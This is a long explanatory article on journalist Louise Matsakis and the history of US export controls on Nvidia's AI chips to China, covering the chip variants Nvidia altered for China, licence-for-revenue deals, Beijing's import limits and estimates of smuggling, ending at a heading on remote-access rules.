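# Louise Matsakis on US chip export controls, Nvidia and China's AI hardware

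## Who Louise Matsakis is and how she covers China's technology

Louise Matsakis is an American technology journalist and a senior business editor at the magazine WIRED. She covers China's technology industry and its ties to the United States, including the dispute over chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2022 the US government began to require a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China, and it told sellers to expect a refusal. Rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a government licence for it are called export controls.

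The US government has changed course more than once since then. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) criticised the Trump administration in June 2026 for relaxing the controls on AI chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department then announced rules against Chinese firms that use American chips in data centres abroad, as Wright (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*.

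### Career

Matsakis covered consumer technology and the internet before she covered China. She was an editor at Mashable and then at Motherboard, VICE Media's technology and science site, and later joined WIRED in New York as a staff writer. She was then interested in internet law, online communities and large companies such as Apple and Google, according to Roush's *Matsakis joins Wired as a staff writer*. She went on to work for NBC News and for Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. An investigation she co-wrote into Shein, the Chinese fast-fashion company, won a 2022 award from the Society of Publishers in Asia, according to Semafor's *Louise Matsakis*.

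Matsakis reported on AI and China's technology industry at Semafor, a news start-up. She then became its deputy news editor, edited breaking news and helped launch a daily newsletter on Asia, according to the World Economic Forum's *Louise Victoria Matsakis*.

She went freelance after Semafor. A ChinaFile biography from that period describes her as a journalist covering technology and China, and as the author of a newsletter about e-commerce and Chinese technology giants. In the first issue of that newsletter, You May Also Like, she described what she saw as a paradox, that ordinary Americans were drawing closer to Chinese manufacturers, companies and social media while relations between Washington and Beijing deteriorated. The number of American students in China had fallen almost to nothing, while millions of Americans in their twenties filled their closets with clothes from Shein. She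 promised to report on how the things people buy from China are made and how they reach their homes. The same approach suits AI chips, since so much of that subject depends on who made a part, who bought it and through whom.

WIRED rehired Matsakis in 2024. Roush (2024), in *Matsakis returns to Wired as a senior editor*, printed the memo in which executive editor Brian Barrett told staff that she would start on the business desk on 11 November and work closely with its US-based reporters. The following summer, she and her colleague Zeyi Yang started *Made in China*, a WIRED newsletter about China. Hickey (2025), in *Louise Matsakis on Made In China*, interviewed her about it for his newsletter, Numlock News, on 3 August 2025, and described it as a joint project by two reporters whose China coverage he already followed.

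### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and using it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions with those numbers. A laptop's general-purpose processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an AI accelerator is a chip built to do thousands. Nvidia's accelerators, including the A100 and its successor, the H100, dominated the Chinese market when the US introduced its export controls.

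Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training means building a model from data. The model predicts something, such as the next word in a sentence, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to improve the next prediction. Developers repeat this over vast amounts of text, and for a leading model they need thousands of accelerators working together. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The model's numbers no longer change, and a single answer needs far less computing than training, though a service with millions of users needs a great deal in total.

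Chipmakers design chips differently for inference and training. In *Chinese firms keep innovating despite restrictions*, an article in the state-run China Daily, Shi (2025) reported that the Chinese company Baidu had announced the Kunlun M100 for large-scale inference and the M300, which is also meant for training very large models.

Training splits work across many chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow connections leave fast chips idle. The speed of this exchange is called interconnect bandwidth. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that the 2022 rule used this measure. The rule restricted a chip only if it passed both of two thresholds: about 300 trillion operations a second and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second. It therefore covered powerful chips meant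 to work together in data centres, but not those meant to work alone in games consoles. Nvidia designed its later chips for China, the A800, H800 and H20, to stay under the US limits then in force.

### Why Washington acted in 2022

American officials gave military reasons first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, lists three Chinese uses of advanced chips and supercomputers: producing advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speeding up military decisions, and committing human rights abuses. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is more detailed and mentions calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles,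 radar and jamming, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

The controls covered even Chinese companies with no military business because an earlier ban on military sales had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips for the military, and according to CSIS the university built new world-leading supercomputers with the banned processors. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to give the armed forces the best commercial technology. A ban on military sales does little if sellers cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, so the Biden administration concluded that it had to cut off everyone in China, including American companies with data centres there.

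Officials also had a broader aim, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced three weeks before the rule came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". In line with that aim, the 2022 package restricted finished accelerators as well as the equipment and components China would need to make its own advanced chips. It also barred chip factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to produce high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.

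US officials wanted to impose export controls before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100s, and while China still had trouble making advanced chips itself, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). When the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, China responded with missile tests and sent warships and aircraft around the island. A former official told the magazine that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for measures already under way. That month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

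All this happened before ChatGPT made the demand for computing power obvious to the public. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* credits the officials with foreseeing that leading AI systems would need thousands of advanced chips, and with designing the controls to wear down China's AI capabilities over time rather than stop its progress at once. A critic who judged the policy by its first-year effects would therefore have been using a standard its designers had not set.

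### Her argument about fear of China

Three months after the rule, Matsakis gave her fullest account of how Americans talk about China. In *What the US-China Divide Means for Tech*, a 12 January 2023 episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Marx interviewed her about her Semafor article on YouTube videos that predicted China's imminent collapse. The videos came from personal-finance channels, promoters of digital collectibles and the religious movement Falun Gong, and some gave the number of days the Chinese economy had left. Matsakis thought most of their makers simply wanted views. The videos interested her because they exaggerated a story she also saw in mainstream newspapers.

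She traced that story back to the 1980s, when Americans feared Japan. She recalled an Atlantic magazine cover about "containing" Japan that showed a sumo wrestler as big as the rest of the earth, and she called it incredibly racist. Marx pointed out that semiconductors were central to that panic too, and that the US government supported its chip industry and made agreements with Japan to regulate chip prices. Matsakis agreed, and complained of "amnesia" about the precedent, since people treat each new rival as the first of its kind. She answers most questions about China with "yes and no", and she used other analysts' phrase "Schrödinger's China" for the habit of describing the country as about to take over the world and about to fall apart at the same time.

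She then asked who benefits from talk of beating China. A politician who wants a chip factory at home or a particular immigration policy can cite China instead of arguing for either on its merits. Technology companies can tell regulators that any restraint will let Beijing win, and can use the same argument to rush out AI products despite known risks. She noted that American social media companies adopted anti-China rhetoric after they lost hope of entering the Chinese market and had less to lose. She said that when people tell her the United States must beat China, she asks what winning would look like, and they often have no answer.

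Her main example was TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. By her count, up to 19 US states had banned it from government devices. Yet other popular Chinese apps, such as the shopping apps Shein and Temu, drew almost no attention, and Congress had passed no national privacy law. She concluded that the bans were a way to win political points. She also suggested that a government serious about human rights abuses in Xinjiang would make it easier for people from there to get asylum.

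Chips came up only briefly in the interview. She called the October rules "earth-shattering and much more strict than anyone expected" and said that they mattered to many companies, even if few Americans thought about them. She did not call the rules unjustified or argue against chip controls, and she told Marx that she understood worries about China in general and that there were real things to be concerned about.

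Insofar as the argument applies to the controls, a defender of them could reply that who gains from a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. If accelerators help China's armed forces design missiles or plan operations, they do so whether or not a senator also wants a factory in his state. People with direct knowledge of military AI still make this case. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon. He holds that advanced American chips in China could threaten US military superiority.

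Anyone who distrusts the hawks because of their interests has the same reason to distrust Nvidia when it argues for sales to China. The TikTok bans cost American companies little, but the chip controls took a large market from Nvidia. By one estimate that CSIS cites, the company had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Its share price fell at the news of the controls, and it has since lobbied to get that market back.

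The official record supports the security case more strongly for supercomputers than for AI. In discussing supercomputers in its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited specific organisations, including four it had blacklisted in 2015 over machines it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. For AI, it listed military uses but described no comparable cases. Some of this gap is to be expected, since governments seldom publish what they know about a rival's weapons.

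Matsakis's criticism does hold against Sullivan's formula, "as large of a lead as possible." She told Marx that it is reasonable to pass a measure against a specific act by China, or for a specific benefit at home, provided the government says which. The military reasons meet that standard, but Sullivan's formula does not, because no lead would ever be large enough to satisfy it and officials could not use it to tell whether a control has worked or should end.

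### Reporting from a distance

Matsakis linked the doomsday videos to a shortage of facts, which she said leads to speculation and fear. China had closed its borders for three years during the pandemic, and she estimated that only a few dozen journalists who published in English were still in the country, with tight limits on their movements. Outsiders had to rely on social media and the few people they could reach.

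Covering Chinese technology remained difficult after the pandemic. Roush's *The challenge of covering China tech* excerpts a Columbia Journalism Review interview with Viola Zhou, who covers the subject for Rest of World. Zhou said that foreign outlets struggle to get journalism visas and that Chinese citizens are usually not allowed to work as foreign correspondents inside the country. Most reporters on the beat, including Zhou, work from outside China by phone and by following people online. She said Chinese executives avoid attention even when business is good, and are especially nervous about the English-language press because anything they say may become part of a story about US-China rivalry.

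Chips are even harder to report on, because a company is unlikely to advertise accelerators it was not supposed to have, and a company with a disappointing domestic chip also has reasons to keep quiet. This makes it easy to write either half of "Schrödinger's China". Semafor's *What new chip export controls mean for Chinese AI*, a short article on the tightening of the rules in October 2023, includes both halves, saying that Chinese companies would have to make do with outdated chips and that the same controls might be a huge gift to Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. Both predictions were reasonable, and they drew on other outlets and analysts' opinions, as quick news summaries usually do.

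Articles on the chip controls are easy to credit to Matsakis by mistake because she has worked for two publications that cover them often. Mendoza (2023) wrote Semafor's *White House considers new AI chip curbs on China*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026) announces WIRED's article of 29 January 2026 on Nvidia's lobbying without naming the reporter, so the article can't be credited to her just because it appeared in WIRED. *Made in China* needs the same care because she shares it with Yang. Editors also influence other people's stories, but readers can't tell how much.

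Matsakis's own statements include both reporting and commentary. Her reporting, such as the Shein investigation, makes factual claims that other evidence can confirm or disprove, while her remarks about amnesia and the meaning of winning are opinions to be judged by the arguments for them. She sometimes offers both together. In the same conversation with Marx, she mentioned her own reporting that the Biden administration had considered limits on investment in companies founded by Chinese nationals, then called the idea dangerous because it would drive away the computer scientists America wants to keep.

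## How the rules shaped Nvidia's chips for China

The October 2022 rule set technical limits on the chips that companies could sell to China without a licence. Within weeks, Nvidia altered one of its best chips to stay within them. The US government changed the limits a year later, and Nvidia brought out another chip for China, altered to meet US limits. In 2025 the government restricted that one too. President Trump then began to license sales in return for a share of the money, and by 2026 the Chinese government was itself limiting purchases.

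### From the A100 to the A800

Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second and exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both of the 2022 rule's thresholds, for processing power and interconnect bandwidth. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that the restrictions put at risk all of the $400 million in sales to China that Nvidia had expected in a single quarter.

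US officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. Allen (2025) attributes this to government sources in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House committee. The officials had also considered that Nvidia might make a chip for China that exceeded one threshold but not the other, but they assumed this would take several years, as a new AI chip usually does.

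Nvidia modified finished A100s instead of designing a new chip. Because manufacturing always leaves some defects, the company builds its chips with spare parts and tiny fuses that it can blow to switch a part off permanently. It blew fuses on the A100s until they exchanged data at 400 GB/s instead of 600, which left their processing power unchanged. Nvidia sold these chips as the A800, which was legal to export because it reached only one of the two thresholds.

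The cut in connection speed slowed training by a smaller proportion, because it affected only the time chips spent exchanging results. If a training run on A100s spends 80 hours calculating and 20 hours exchanging results, the exchanges take one and a half times as long on A800s, or 30 hours, and the whole run takes 110 hours instead of 100. Engineers can reduce even this delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data.

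Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100. The H100 exchanges data at 900 GB/s, and its version for China, the H800, at 400 GB/s. This was a deeper cut, and the run in the same example would take 125 hours. But the H800 kept the H100's processor, which is about three times as fast as the A100's.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed what a skilled team could do with the H800. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, added up across all the chips. Many of DeepSeek's technical improvements suit chips with slow connections. Allen regards this as strong evidence that the company did use H800s, though not that it used only H800s.

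Former officials told Allen that the Biden administration knew by December 2022 that A800 and H800 sales were defeating its policy. The administration did not change the rule until October 2023. In the year through that month, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from the two chips, but Allen believes China bought an enormous number of them.

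### The October 2023 rule and the H20

The new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test. Officials now scored each chip on total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. At 16 bits, the A800 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and the H800 scored 15,824.

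To stop companies from getting round this by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, the rule also set lower limits that depended on a chip's performance density, which is its score divided by its area in square millimetres. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, below the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips and kept the processor the same. It did the reverse for the H20, reducing the processor's computing power while keeping the H100's full connection speed. The rule set no limit on memory either, and Nvidia gave the H20 more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the H100 had. HBM is the fast memory used in AI accelerators, stacked in layers and placed next to the processor.

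The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the versions of these chips that go into large servers, with processing power measured at 16 bits. It includes the H200, a later chip that Nvidia didn't design for China.

| Chip | Processing power (trillion operations a second) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | US position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
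| A100 | 312 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 | Restricted in April 2025, licences agreed that August |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

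### Why a weak training chip can be good at inference

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but it is faster for some work. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, but it does only about two operations on each number, so memory speed matters more than processor speed.

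To write each token for a single user, a chip must read the whole model from memory. The H20 can read a model of 70 billion numbers, which fill 70 gigabytes, about 57 times a second, and this limits it to 57 tokens a second. The H100's limit is about 48. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, and the H20 could perform those a thousand times a second, so even its weak processor is idle most of the time.

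In training, by contrast, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It can read each number from memory once and use it for all of them, so processing power limits its speed. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100. The H20's lead in inference also shrinks when a service answers many users at once, because the chip then uses each number many times.

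A limit on processing power was therefore a reasonable way to slow training, but it did little to restrict inference. That mattered more once developers began training models partly by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the good answers, because generating those attempts is inference.

Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024 (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*).

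### A licence for 15 percent

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and their equivalents. In a filing to investors, Nvidia described the equivalents by their memory and interconnect bandwidth, the two strengths that the 2023 rule had not restricted. The company said it would take a $5.5 billion charge, mainly for stock made for China that it could no longer sell there. Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Lim that DeepSeek's success with less powerful chips had alarmed the US government. He also expected chip controls to become part of any trade deal with China.

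China produces about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it had stopped exporting them in response to Trump's tariffs. In July, as part of a truce in the trade war, Washington signalled that it would license the H20 after all. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China in exchange for the licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

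Members of both parties objected to the deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, did not want the government to have an incentive to license technology that improves Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the deal showed China and America's allies that US security principles were negotiable for the right fee. Jennifer Lind, who studies international relations at Dartmouth College, concluded that what companies could sell now depended on political whim rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power.

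The payment is hard to defend on security grounds. An H20 can do the same work for the Chinese armed forces whether or not the Treasury gets 15 percent of the price, and if the chip is harmless, Nvidia shouldn't need a licence. The exchange for rare earths is easier to justify. American factories needed the metals, and a government may reasonably accept some risk from chips to end a shortage that also affects its own arms industry. That reasoning applies to the July decision but not to the payment. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group saw the 15 percent as an add-on and an opportunity to raise revenue.

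### The H200 and Beijing's limits

Trump went further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. This time the government made an exception to its limits for a chip that Nvidia hadn't altered for China.

From January 2026 officials considered each application to export H200s separately, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The government's share rose to 25 percent, which it collected through a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them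 on to China. This arrangement avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

By then the Chinese government was the greater obstacle. It had started to discourage purchases in August 2025, as soon as the H20 deal became public. Gordon reported that officials warned companies in government-related work against Nvidia's chips, and that a social media account linked to state television said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Regulators also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip posed security risks, after a White House adviser suggested building location tracking into such chips to prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches and back doors" and shouldn't have any.

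Beijing's limits on the H200 were stricter. By July 2026 the US had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the Chinese government began granting import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For many of those chips that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

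Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies each had about 10,000 H200s by November, roughly a tenth of what their US licences were thought to allow. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion total revenue it reported for that quarter. In the results it published before the April 2025 restriction, customers billed in China had accounted for 13 percent of revenue.

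Kress also left these sales out of her forecast for the next quarter, but the forecast alone is weak evidence compared with her statement that shipments had stopped. In August, Nvidia had also predicted no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026), and then made the $2.4 billion.

She didn't say why they had stopped or whether they would resume. Beijing's limits could explain it, since Nvidia had little reason to add to the chips in Hong Kong. Pressure from Washington could also explain it. Nvidia's business in China was under growing scrutiny, and the Commerce Department had issued its rules on Chinese use of chips abroad the day before Kress spoke.

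Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). As of early December, the company had not announced that H200 sales to China would resume. Huang's return makes a new attempt more likely, since he lobbied for the licences, but he can't overrule either government.

### The case for selling and the case against

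Matsakis asks people who want to beat China what winning would look like, and Trump administration officials have given an answer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent said he didn't want Huawei to supply the rest of the world or "the standard to become Chinese". On this view, the US wins if Chinese programmers and other countries keep building AI on American chips.

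The argument depends mostly on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to move its work to Huawei's tools, CANN. Allen estimates that a full move would take a company like DeepSeek several years, and says many of Huawei's chips are underused because of a lack of compatible software. Every Chinese programmer who works with CUDA adds to Nvidia's advantage. If the US cuts those programmers off, they have a reason to improve CANN instead, and customers outside China may eventually use it too.

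Huang makes a broader version of this case. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but that doesn't affect the point about software.

Opponents of sales care more about what the chips can do now. A buyer can train models on an H200 as soon as it is running, while any American influence from the sale would come later, if at all. Their best example is the H800. The US allowed its sale for a year, and DeepSeek then used H800s to train the model that alarmed Washington. Allen adds that TSMC hasn't been able to make enough chips to meet demand for Nvidia's products. When supply is that short, selling a chip to a Chinese data centre can leave one fewer for American data centres.

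Lutnick tried to reconcile the two aims by dismissing the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, which suggests that the US could keep Chinese customers without giving them much. But customers stay only if Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's, and Gordon noted that by August 2025 Huawei's chips already compared well with those Nvidia could sell in China. To keep those customers, the US would have to allow stronger chips each time Huawei improved. The H200 decision fits this pattern, and it removed most of the protection that Lutnick's remark had implied.

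Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is a more serious problem for the dependence argument. A customer becomes dependent only if it can keep buying, and the Chinese government decides how many chips its companies may import. If it lets in just enough to cover a shortage and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers, China would get the computing power without much of the dependence. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing wouldn't hold back 600,000 chips that its own companies want unless it feared those companies would come to depend on Nvidia, but that fear also makes it unlikely to let the policy succeed.

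It is harder to judge whether a ban speeds up China's own chip industry. Einstein expected the H20 restriction to do so. Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, reports that analysts predicted the same after Huang's resignation, along with short-term trouble for Chinese AI companies. Yet China was already spending heavily while Nvidia's chips were on sale. In 2024, when Nvidia shipped the $12 billion in H20s, China put another $47.5 billion into its national semiconductor fund. Supporters of sales could answer that Beijing was reacting to earlier US restrictions, since Huawei had lost access to advanced foreign chips in 2020. Either way, a few more years of H20s or H200s would probably not persuade China to stop investing in its own chips. The delay a ban causes therefore matters more to someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive than to someone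 who expects a contest lasting decades.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips has also survived the bans. A Reuters review, described in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects planned around Nvidia chips that the US restricts. The projects ranged from rich coastal cities to remote western provinces, even though Nvidia said that export controls had effectively shut it out of the market. Four years after the first controls, these developers still preferred Nvidia, even without a steady legal supply. Their plans suggest that they expected to get the chips anyway.

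## Smuggling, overseas subsidiaries and rented computing power

Chinese companies have had three ways to get computing power from chips the US won't license: buying smuggled chips inside China, buying chips through a subsidiary in another country, or renting time on chips that someone else owns abroad (remote access).

Sending a restricted chip to China without a licence has been illegal since the US restricted that chip, which it did in 2022 for the A100 and H100. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, though later government announcements caused confusion about this. Renting computing power was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when a new rule restricted it on a large scale.

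### How much smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that through 2025 smugglers moved chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half H100s. The median estimate is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported before the US restricted them in April 2025.

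Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of China's total computing power by its reckoning, which implies a total of nearly 2 million. Its figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to about 1.2 million, which gives a similar total of 1.86 million when smuggled chips are included. With the same 1.2 million, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

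Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first counted chips that left legitimate supply chains. US indictments and press investigations describe cases that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the total but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

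The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. For example, 150,000 H100-equivalents remaining after the reductions would imply a true total of 600,000 if they were a quarter of what smugglers moved, under 190,000 if they were 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI's own calculation gave a median of 530,000.

Epoch AI then looked at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors can look for customers openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor described an order for 2,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales, from about 200 chips to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

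The two results are close, but they share some cases, and both depend on guesses about what reporters missed. Earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates provide only limited support because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

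Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they allege that most of the servers went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, and allows in its model for the chance that none reached China.

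The press evidence comes mainly from Bloomberg, the Financial Times, The Information and the two American newspapers, not from Semafor or WIRED, where Matsakis has covered China.

### Why trade records show so few

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched documents for restricted Nvidia chips but did not estimate a total. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 of the chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

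The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, all the purchases and shipments total roughly 500 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, before converting them into H100-equivalents.

C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it, so a difference this large doesn't count against Epoch AI. Smugglers have a reason to leave the name off a customs form. The purchasing records cover only public institutions, over about six months, and private companies seldom publish what they buy. Even the universities' chips were hard to find, because the sellers had bundled them into much larger contracts. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, though they can't show by how much.

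The records are better evidence about who gets the chips. Most of the institutions that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but a laboratory can do useful research with a handful, so these purchases are directly relevant to the military reasons for the controls. Epoch AI's total doesn't separate military users from commercial ones.

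### Purchases by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company's subsidiary can run a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without any chip entering China. The October 2023 rule, which took effect that November, therefore required a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had also restated some older requirements, and companies could not be sure which of these still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

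Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that by June 2026 Trump administration officials feared companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy servers with Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad. She described such purchases as legal, but the Commerce Department disagrees. On 31 May the department said in guidance that the licence requirement had applied since November 2023 and remained fully in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified existing requirements (Tolomia, 2026).

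If the department is right, anyone who sold to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the rules. But the department took a year to correct the impression its announcement had left, and a seller could use that delay to contest a penalty. Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that entered China, so it excludes any chips that Chinese companies bought this way and kept abroad.

### Megaspeed and the government's delay

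The Megaspeed case could involve all three routes. If its missing processors went to China, someone smuggled them. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, Nvidia needed a licence to sell it restricted chips after November 2023, even chips that never left Malaysia. C4ADS found only that some of its owners may have ties to China, which would not by itself require a licence. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies, but that was generally legal.

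The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In a joint statement in November 2026, the two departments referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether companies re-exported chips from the country.

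Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the government weighed enforcement against its trade truce with Beijing, as it had with the H20 licences in 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. Reports differ on his position because Nvidia's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board reversed itself on 23 November, and Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive on 3 December.

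The relationship matters for export policy because the controls depend partly on sellers checking their own customers. Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

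In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips, and neither shows how carefully Nvidia checked a customer that bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware.

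### The November 2026 rule on remote access

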